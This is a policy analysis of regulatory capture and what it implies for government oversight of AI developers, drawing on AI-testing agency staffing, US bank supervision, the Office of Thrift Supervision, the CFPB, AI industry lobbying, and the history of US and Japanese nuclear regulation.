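The US testing center, CAISSI, can offer only government pay when it hires from a much richer industry. NIST (2025) advertised a job there at $120,579 to $195,200 a year in December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the usual federal cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. That would be roughly $400,000 and $1 million. Thomas also uses $1 million as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. The patent examiners faced a much smaller gap. After two years they earned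 about $75,000 to $104,000, and those with law degrees could start at up to $160,000 outside the patent office.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, the center's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people if it spent nothing on computing. The institute also counts part of a federal loan, which brings the center's money for 2026 to about $15 million, enough for 43 people. It thinks the center needs at least $84 million to do all the work assigned to it under the administration's AI plan. The president requested $27 million for the center in his 2027 budget.

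A shortage of qualified staff can make an agency lenient unintentionally. Evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's output to find out whether it failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the test was broken. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites reports that developers have given outside evaluators very little time. An agency that can't repeat a test in time has to trust the developer's engineers or delay every doubtful release.

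Britain's AI Security Institute offered technical staff up to £145,000 in its 2025 job advertisements, close to the top of the American range, so its advantage over CAISI is more likely to come from its bigger budget than from higher salaries. It has recruited senior people from the labs, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung helped set up the institute and became its chief technology officer. She stepped back in September 2026 for personal reasons, became its vice-chair and took a part-time post at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

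The EU's AI Office planned for more than 140 staff when the European Commission set it up in 2024, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. Only some of the staff work on frontier models. EU officials must tell the Commission about any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or the interests of a firm with which they are negotiating a job. A recruit who keeps shares in a developer would normally have to avoid work on its models. CAISI can also bring people in as guest researchers or through nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. These arrangements avoid the pay limits but can also raise conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit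 shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes staff whom a Biden adviser brought in under a little-known hiring law. They had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, which some people called a conflict of interest.

A lab background can also be a political liability. Collin Burns, the director whom the administration dropped within days in April, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that the department had chosen to go in another direction. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report, attributes his removal to officials' concern about his time at Anthropic. Anthropic was then fighting the administration, so officials may have worried more that he would be loyal to an opponent than that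 he would be lenient with the industry.

### Would cooling-off periods help?

A cooling-off period stops former officials from dealing with their old agency, or from joining firms it regulates, for a set time. The SEC's one-year rule for senior officials is fairly weak. According to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, a former enforcement chief could not appear before the agency for clients during that year but could still advise them behind the scenes.

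A stronger rule would be expensive for AI staff. An engineer who could earn $1 million and accepts $195,200 gives up about $1.6 million over two years. Having to spend an unpaid year away from every developer afterward could raise that to $2.6 million. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose evidence of favoritism is the strongest, warn that it does not by itself justify such limits, because they could deter talented people from public service. The limits could also remove an incentive to work hard.

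Narrower rules look better. Kubic and colleagues' finding that bias fades suggests keeping new hires off their former employer's models for a few years. This works less well when there are so few developers. A tester who came from Anthropic and is negotiating for a job at Google could work on neither company's models, and a small agency might have nobody else with the right skills. A second tester could also check a random sample of approvals, providing the supervision that the patent office lacked. This check would cover officials who hope for a job at a developer as well as those already negotiating for one.

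### Paying testers more

Special federal pay scales can exceed the normal cap, but the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts their maximum at around $250,000. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million, and he counts this in favor of a self-regulatory organization, which could set its own salaries. The Federation of American Scientists prefers a federally funded research center run by an outside organization. Such a center could also pay more but would take about 18 months to set up. Funding would still limit hiring, since CAISSI's whole appropriation would pay for only ten engineers at $1 million each.

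The pay gap may matter less than it seems to. The federation notes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs at drastically lower salaries because they want freedom to choose their problems and publish. An overseer could offer the same freedom, but this year CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on particular models, which probably makes it less attractive to these researchers.

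### Making evaluation a profession

Nguyen and colleagues want AI testing to become a career, with stable jobs, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships that students repay by working for the government. Thomas suggests that the safety officers who sign off on tests inside companies could need a license, which they would keep if they changed jobs.

The SEC lawyers who joined specialist firms had good reason to be tough because many firms valued their skill. If AI testers could move among regulators, auditors, insurers and universities, a reputation for finding flaws would help their careers more, and they would depend less on the goodwill of any one developer.

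The market for independent evaluators hardly exists yet. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state recognize them, but it does not require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and they worry that evaluators who work inside those companies will come to see testing as the companies do. Government scholarships could train more people, but a student who won one in 2027 might not start work until around 2030. Until then, the overseers will mostly have to hire people from the developers or do without them.

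## Do agencies go easier on firms that fund them or can leave them?

An agency may depend on an industry's money even if its officials don't want jobs there. Washington Mutual's fees supplied 12 to 15 percent of its regulator's budget before the bank collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history. Banking is useful for studying this dependence because US banks can choose among supervisors that enforce much the same rules.

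### How an industry gains influence over its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because each firm has more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $200 million a year and be worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people. Its total benefit of $1.5 billion a year would exceed its $1 billion cost. But a developer would be willing to spend $10 million on lobbyists to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would take an afternoon to defend a $5 benefit. Politicians would hear mostly from the developers, who can also offer campaign money.

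Sam Peltzman, another economist, replied in 1976 that politicians were unlikely to give the industry everything it wanted, because they lose support when they anger voters. In his model, a politician sets an industry's price and stops raising it when the next increase would lose as much support among consumers as it gains from the industry. The price ends up between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

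The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose an official decides how many weeks of testing, w, to require before a release, and the political support for the decision is

(12w − w²) − 4w.

The part in brackets is the public's approval, and 4w is the industry's opposition. The official would require 6 weeks if only the public counted and none if only the industry did. When both count, the best choice is 4 weeks. An accident that doubled the weight of public approval would raise that to 5, while a lobbying campaign that doubled the industry's opposition would instead lower it to 2. Peltzman also expected regulators to protect producers more in a slump and consumers more in a boom.

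Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), thought that the outcome depended on who pays for a policy and who gains from it.

| | A few pay | Many pay a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics, as when unions and employers fought over workplace safety | Client politics, as when the airlines' old regulator kept new competitors out |
| **Many gain a little** | Entrepreneurial politics, as when Ralph Nader campaigned for car safety rules | Majoritarian politics, as with Social Security |

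Stigler's theory of capture fits client politics best. Safety rules for frontier AI mostly produce entrepreneurial politics, since a few developers pay for them and the public benefits. Wilson thought such laws usually needed a scandal or a skilled campaigner to pass. The risk of capture comes later, when the public has lost interest and the agency hears mainly from the companies. Advocacy groups, courts and the press can prevent capture if they keep paying attention.

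Regulators also depend on industry for information. Bank regulators have let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital the banks must hold. The banks know their loans best, but each has a reason to submit the model that makes its loans look safest. An AI overseer that relies on a developer's tests has the same problem, even when the developer is honest.

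A lenient decision can have many other causes, so few studies meet all of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for showing capture.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank supervision comes close to the ideal test, in which two agencies judge the same firm under the same rules. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners took turns inspecting state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the two groups of examiners using inspections from 1996 to 2010. A schedule decided whose turn it was, so neither group was assigned the weaker banks.

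Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. A bad rating raises a bank's deposit insurance premiums and can block a merger. Only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and 45 percent of the upgrades. Among banks the states shared with the Federal Reserve, the Fed made 73 percent of the downgrades. The gap was widest in the management score, which depends most on the examiner's judgment.

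Most examinations left the rating unchanged, so the gap was smaller than these shares suggest. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 points at the first federal examination, and the next state examination reversed much of that, about 0.05 points.

Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns after federal examinations than after examinations by other regulators. Their lending grew no more slowly, so there was no sign that strict supervision had restricted credit.

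When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was also 40 percent more likely to end up on the list of problem banks. Agarwal and colleagues do not treat this as proof that leniency caused the banks' problems. They also note that a country with no problem banks would probably be taking too little risk.

Of the three explanations tested for the states' leniency, concern for the local economy had the strongest support. Where unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal examiners was about 50 percent larger. This matches Peltzman's prediction about slumps, although an official can want to save local jobs without any pressure from a bank.

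Weak staffing also mattered. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. States whose examiners more often found jobs in finance were also closer to it, which fits the view that banks hire regulators for their skill. The third explanation was corruption or capture, but measures of it, such as the number of officials convicted of corruption, did not predict leniency.

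These explanations are hard to separate. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in a 2012 draft that capture by the industry could account for some of the differences, but they withdrew this in the later version. If an agency serves every worker and borrower in the state, it can favor banks without being captured by them. For AI, this suggests that a regulator might go easy on a developer that its government depends on for jobs or tax revenue, even if its officials are honest and it collects no fees.

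The 1994 law also made supervision milder. Before the rotation, banks typically faced both federal and state examiners in each cycle, and afterwards only one. Compared with similar national banks and thrifts, they then got better ratings, held slightly less equity and reported fewer bad loans. A strict agency therefore loses some of its effect when it shares its work with a lenient one. The same could happen to a federal AI overseer that accepted a more lenient state's tests in place of its own.

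A similar comparison is possible in Europe, where a central supervisor took charge of the largest banks. *Supranational supervision* reports that national supervisors had favored larger banks and that the central supervisor ended this favoritism. But the central supervisor also learned less from the banks' risk models, and companies that borrowed mainly from the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employment. A supervisor more distant from an industry can know less about it, and stricter supervision is not always better.

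### Fees and the freedom to leave

Kisin and Manela's *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014) studies how a supervisor's income relates to its behavior. In the rotating examinations, state supervisors charged fees that rose with a bank's assets, while the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charged nothing for an examination. If fees made supervisors more lenient, the states should have been most lenient with the largest banks.

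The gap between state and federal ratings was about 30 percent wider for banks one standard deviation larger. Large banks pay more in fees, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that they also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch regulators. The result fits what Stigler would have predicted, but it can't show that fees were the reason.

Fees probably matter most when a firm can take them elsewhere. An American bank chooses a national or a state charter, and each comes with a different supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks opened in, or moved to, the states with softer supervisors. In 2009 the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argued in *Neglect and Inaction* that fee-funded federal regulators had come to see banks as customers and avoided actions that might drive them away.

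Other regulators depend on fees from firms that cannot easily switch to a competing regulator. Drug companies help fund the FDA but cannot choose another American regulator for their drugs, and securities brokers generally cannot leave FINRA for a rival.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The US Treasury's Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) depended on fees from firms that could leave it. Congress created it in 1989 to oversee thrifts, the savings banks that mostly make home loans. Its largest client, Washington Mutual, paid at least $30 million a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. The agency's implied total budget was roughly $200 million to $250 million. If a tough order had made Washington Mutual 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the agency would have lost at least $6 million a year in expected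 fees.

Between 2004 and 2008, the agency's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, but the agency never began a formal enforcement case. It kept the bank's rating at 2, which means fundamentally sound, until 2008. When one examiner called loans based on unverified incomes a flawed product, managers told him that his view was not the agency's policy. These details come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

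The agency also slowed down other regulators. When federal regulators drafted joint guidance on risky mortgages in 2006, it argued for weaker limits, using Washington Mutual's own figures on the business the company would lose. It then gave its thrifts more than a year longer to comply than other regulators gave their banks. It also refused to let the FDIC join an examination of Washington Mutual or see the company's loan files.

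In 2007 Countrywide Financial, a huge mortgage lender, became a thrift, which put it under the OTS's supervision. Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which found that one of Countrywide's existing supervisors had been examining its property appraisals more closely. Another, the Fed, disliked its option mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. The economist Dean Baker wrote in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that the company switched to get less scrutiny of its lending.

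Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, after depositors withdrew $17 billion in a few days. Its remaining deposits of about $188 billion were four times the size of the federal insurance fund, and only a quick sale to JPMorgan Chase spared the fund. In 2010 Congress abolished the OTS and gave most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and is also funded by fees.

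By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is strong but incomplete. The agency's own examiners had called the lending unsafe, which provides the measure of the public interest. The agency then failed to act on their findings and used figures from the bank to resist stricter guidance. But the case lacks proof that fees or the fear of losing the bank drove these decisions. The agency's leaders may have believed that a profitable bank was a safe one, as many people did while house prices were rising. The subcommittee found that the bank's short-term profits had persuaded officials not to intervene.

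Agencies without the same dependence failed too. The FDIC had backup powers over Washington Mutual and did not use them. One of its senior officials told investigators that other regulators would have seen a separate enforcement action as an "act of war." Carrigan recounts a congressman's complaint that neither the New York Fed nor the SEC had stopped Lehman Brothers from hiding its debts. The official commission on the crisis could not agree on its causes. According to R Street (2016), a free-market think tank, one commissioner mainly blamed the government's involvement in the market.

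### Influence that goes through Congress

A bank can also gain leniency without paying its regulator. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* reports that US regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. Lobbying banks were also about 12 percent more likely to default and earned almost 50 percent less on their assets, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research with the same title. This makes it less likely that they avoided enforcement by showing officials that they were safer.

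*Does political influence distort banking regulation?* found that from 2000 to 2015 a bank was less likely to face formal enforcement if a politician from the state where it was headquartered chaired a congressional committee on banking. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes banks under scrutiny that opened branches in committee members' districts just before elections and later faced less enforcement from the regulators those members oversaw. Only 10 to 13 of the 917 banks in that sample did this.

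These results suggest that choosing the right agency may not solve the problem, because a committee chair can still pressure a regulator that collects no fees or has no other duties.

### An agency for consumers only

The law that abolished the OTS also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Congress transferred consumer protection to the bureau from the Fed, the FDIC, the OTS and other agencies, which had all treated it as secondary. Carrigan notes that the CFPB was the first federal agency devoted solely to protecting consumers in financial markets. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve and charges no fees, so no bank can reduce its funding by changing charters.

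By the end of 2024 the bureau had won roughly $20 billion for consumers in refunds, canceled debts and other relief, and about $5 billion in penalties. In 2016 it fined the bank Wells Fargo $100 million for opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The Comptroller's office, the bank's main supervisor, fined it $35 million for the same practices. The office had heard of hundreds of related complaints as early as 2010. On the same facts, the protective agency looks stricter than the fee-funded one, though both acted only after the Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in 2013 and the city sued in 2015.

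The bureau had a single mission, independent funding and founders who wanted tough enforcement, so its record cannot show which of these made it strict.

Critics thought the agency had too much power and too little supervision. Congress did not vote on its yearly budget, and at first the president could not dismiss its single director at will. The Supreme Court ended the director's protection in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. Others objected to the cost of the new rules. In *Has Financial Regulation Been a Flop?*, Calomiris (2018) noted that the share of banks offering free checking accounts fell from 75 percent before the 2010 law to 37 percent in 2015. But he was criticizing the whole law, and a likely cause of the drop is a limit on debit card charges set by the Fed, not by this agency.

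In 2025, President Trump's appointees halted most of the bureau's work and dropped pending lawsuits, including one against the bank Capital One. The year before, the bureau had issued a rule capping most credit card late fees at $8. In April 2025, the bureau and the banking groups suing over the rule jointly asked a judge to throw it out, and the judge did. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau may draw from the Fed by almost half.

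The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff, but a judge blocked this in March 2025. On June 19, 2026, an appeals court stopped a revised plan to cut about two-thirds (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the cut at about half of the remaining workforce, so the two figures probably start from different totals. The trial judge has to review the plan first. In late September another federal judge ruled that the attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, the third to do so (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

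The bureau's history supports both sides. Its mission and funding seem to have made it stricter than its predecessors while its leaders wanted enforcement, but they did not keep it strict once its leaders no longer did. The statute has mainly protected the bureau's existence. Wilson's categories help explain why it had few defenders with much to lose, since the bureau matters a great deal to each bank but only a little to each customer.

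### When companies want stricter rules

A captured agency isn't always lenient, because established firms often want rules that keep others out. Stigler's examples included the limits that US states put on truck weights in the 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits because trucks competed with them.

In *Remarks at the University of Minnesota School of Law, February 13, 2013* (2013), a speaker from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that bank regulators protect existing banks. Anyone who wants to open a new bank needs approval, and regulators consider how it would affect the competition. Officials may believe, perhaps correctly, that protected banks take fewer risks.

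Firms can also benefit when an agency watches them closely. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti 2017) studied banks that the Fed unexpectedly began to monitor less. Their stock market value fell by about 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity, presumably because shareholders had been relying on the Fed to catch bad management. An AI developer might similarly welcome a strict public tester if customers trusted the results.

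A fixed compliance cost hurts small firms most. Suppose a testing law costs every developer $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, and a startup with $50 million would spend 40 percent. The large developer might support the law partly for this reason, even if it publicly cites safety. New York's law avoids much of the problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With a threshold like this, an AI regulator could be strict with the largest firms without protecting them from new rivals.

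This makes it harder to judge an overseer by how strict it is. If the largest developers ask for a tough licensing agency and get one, the agency might be protecting the public, the developers or both. One sign would be how it treats a newcomer whose model is no more dangerous than those already on the market.

### What AI companies have done to influence policy

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the AI industry might capture that policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, although some feared rules that favored certain goals over others. These are opinions about what might happen, not measurements of how much any policy changed.

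California offers better evidence. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have made developers liable for some severe harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and Anthropic endorsed it. New York's bill also became milder before the governor signed it. In both states, the policy shifted after companies tried to shift it. But some independent researchers thought the vetoed California bill was a mistake, so it is hard to show that the shift went against the public interest.

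The industry does not always win. In 2025 several large technology companies supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. The House passed it, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly opposed the ban, so the developers were divided. That summer the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. An AI regulator might therefore hear conflicting messages from its industry, whereas Macey's single-industry regulator would hear only one.

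The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in 2025 that technology companies were spending about €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. That spending doesn't show that the lobbying succeeded, and the EU's AI Office still got the power to fine developers.

The lesson from thrifts applies most directly to proposals that would let developers choose who checks them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes "regulatory markets," an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which governments license private regulators that compete to oversee AI developers. Government would set the goals and audit the regulators. Competition could bring in expertise that a public agency cannot afford, but a developer unhappy with one regulator could switch to another, as Countrywide did. The White House accord already lets each company choose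 its own auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could assign and pay auditors the same way. If five developers of equal size paid for the fund, each would supply 20 percent of it, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied of the OTS's budget, but none could switch to a more lenient auditor.

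## What happened when nuclear regulation was separated from promotion?

Congress's 1974 overhaul of nuclear oversight was a cleaner test of reorganization than its later abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed reactors, and gave responsibility for safety to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The United States had this separate regulator more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, whereas such regulators are usually created after a disaster, as Japan's was.

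### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the atomic weapons program. In 1954 it opened the technology to private companies, largely because officials feared losing the lead to Britain and especially the Soviet Union. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, lists the three jobs the AEC then had: making weapons, encouraging a nuclear power industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. One commissioner said in 1955 that the great danger was "unnecessary regulation."

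The conflict showed the next year. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was meant to produce more fuel than it used. The AEC's outside safety advisers wrote that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

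The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. They added the word "conditional," meaning that the company had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor, and they refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. The Trade Office in the invented case similarly allowed a model's release on a promise to repeat the test. In 1966 some of the fuel in the finished reactor melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

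Congressional staff considered a separate regulator after this dispute but decided against it, mainly because they doubted a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. Congress instead passed smaller reforms in 1957 that gave the safety advisers legal status, made their reports public and required a hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked the reforms but did not fight them hard, because Senator Clinton Anderson had attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor.

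Walker and Wellock describe commissioners who thought a serious accident very unlikely and expected research to answer the open questions in time, while Congress pressed them every year for visible progress on reactors. Walker and Wellock don't describe the commissioners as careless, and their account roughly matches what the multitask argument predicts.

### The emergency-cooling dispute

Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were designed to produce 800 megawatts or more, although nobody had run one larger than about 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by 50 percent and its caseload by 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

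Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it could melt if a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped. Engineers had always counted on the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, to hold whatever came out, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that it might not hold in a large reactor. Public safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water, and nobody had tested one under realistic conditions. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho to do this, but it kept diverting money from it to its breeder program, over the objections of its own regulatory staff.

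In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break that had drained the model. The model was too small to show what would happen in a real plant, but the result surprised the researchers and raised doubts about the calculations the AEC used to license reactors.

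The news came as utilities were pushing for faster licensing and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Critics attacked the rules, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories privately shared their doubts. The hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule, issued in December 1973, was only modestly stricter. Among other changes, it lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

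The AEC may well have been right about the emergency cooling equipment, which worked better than predicted when the Idaho reactor first tested it with nuclear fuel in December 1978. But the AEC could not have known that in 1971, and its haste persuaded many people that it cared more about reactors than about safety.

The AEC was also becoming stricter before it was broken up. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100, despite industry protests. That July a federal court ruled that the agency had made "a mockery" of the new law on environmental reviews, and the AEC chose not to appeal. In October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry executives that he saw the agency as a referee and that it would no longer fight their battles.

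### What the 1974 law did

Critics of nuclear power wanted the AEC split to get a stricter regulator, while Nixon, facing the oil embargo of 1973 and 1974, wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, calls separating regulation from promotion an "additional purpose" of a law mostly about energy research. The case is more useful as evidence because many of the law's supporters were not looking for a strict agency.

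The NRC opened in January 1975. The AEC's other work went to a new research agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a memo to President Ford, the NRC would have about 1,900 employees and $140 million, compared with 7,124 employees and nearly $4.2 billion for the research agency. The law gave the NRC its own research office, so nobody could divert its safety money to building breeder reactors. The law also required companies to report serious defects.

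Much else stayed the same. The Senate committee described the new commission as based on the AEC's regulatory division, with a revised internal organization. The staff brought their rules, files and pending applications with them, and the first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. In September 1974 the AEC ordered about twenty reactors to shut down so their owners could check for cracked pipes. In January 1975 the NRC, less than two weeks old, gave a similar order after more cracks were found. The main difference was at the top, where officials responsible for promoting reactors could no longer overrule the safety staff.

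NRC (2014), a post on the agency's own blog, credits the split with leading the way to "credible oversight" of the industry, but the first big outside inquiry was much more critical.

### The test at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, very little radioactivity got out, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

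President Carter asked John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission noted that the 1974 law was meant to separate the NRC from promoting nuclear power, but found that the agency was still so preoccupied with licensing plants that overall safety came second. One serving NRC commissioner told the commission that the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry."

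The inquiry found that when a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC's staff could label it "generic" and then finish licensing each plant without solving it. The staff had also failed to pass on a warning to other plants from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where in 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling.

The Kemeny commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission and strengthened its chairman instead.

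The Kemeny commission's inquiry is strong evidence that changing the agency's mandate didn't change its staff's mission, as Wilson would have expected. It is weaker evidence that the split achieved nothing, because the commission compared the NRC with what a good regulator would do rather than with the AEC. The table lists what each period brought.

| | AEC, to 1974 | NRC before the accident, 1975–79 | NRC after the accident |
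|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision on safety | Commissioners who also promoted reactors | Commissioners responsible only for regulation | The same, with a stronger chairman |
| Main new rules | Emergency cooling; much lower radiation releases | Tighter security against theft and sabotage | Operator training, control rooms, small leaks, fire protection, evacuation plans |
| Inspectors based at plants | None | Program began in 1978 | At least two at each site |
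| Maximum fine per violation | $5,000 | $5,000 | $100,000, from 1980 |

Most of the big changes are in the last column, and the fine is the clearest example. Time's *Energy* reported that the $155,000 fine the NRC proposed for Three Mile Island's operator was the legal maximum, and the limits rose only when Congress changed the statute. Reorganizing the staff could not have raised them.

### Separating the split from everything else

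A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the split's effect on reactor orders. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 4 in 1975, and they have ordered hardly any since 1978. But electricity demand, which had been doubling every ten years, stopped growing in 1974 after the oil shock, and many utilities no longer needed the plants they had planned.

The rise in construction costs is also hard to blame on the new agency. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the real cost per unit of nuclear capacity rose about 142 percent between plants finished in 1971 and those finished in 1978. Most of the later plants had started under the AEC, when reactor designs were quickly getting larger and the regulatory staff were still learning what large reactors needed. In 2020, engineers at MIT found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than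 half of the further rise between 1976 and 1987. Some of that came from regulation, since builders had to redo work when rules changed, and some came from bad management.

The environmental law of 1970 would have lengthened reviews no matter which agency ran them. In Congress, the joint committee that had pushed the AEC to build faster lost its powers and closed in 1977, so the NRC answered to committees less attached to the industry.

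The split itself seems to have had modest effects: a protected research budget, final decisions that no promoter could override, some security rules and the first resident inspectors. It may also have mattered after the accident, when officials responsible only for safety could impose costly changes without having to explain them to colleagues promoting reactors. That is plausible but impossible to prove, because nobody knows what the AEC would have done after a similar meltdown.

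The NRC's later record is mixed. It paused new operating licenses after the Three Mile Island accident, then granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980. In 1984 one of its licensing boards refused a license to the Byron plant in Illinois over the quality of its construction, the first refusal of its kind, but an appeal board reversed the decision within months. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor for an inspection, but the agency let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner money. The NRC later fined the owner $5.45 million.

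### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, opened in 2001 inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On paper it was a distinct body, with a second commission checking its work, but officials rotated between promoting the industry and inspecting it, and some took jobs with utilities when they retired.

Before the disaster, the agency appeared to treat the companies it regulated as clients. In 2000 an inspector reported that Tokyo Electric, the country's largest utility, had concealed cracks at its plants. The authorities gave the company his name and took about two years to make the matter public. Later inquiries found that the agency had encouraged utilities to pack public meetings with supporters of a new kind of nuclear fuel.

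On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the company. The commission found that the agency and Tokyo Electric had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could knock out all power, and that the agency had ordered no repairs. The agency had also learned of American measures for keeping reactors cool after a terrorist attack, including portable equipment, but had not passed them on to the utilities.

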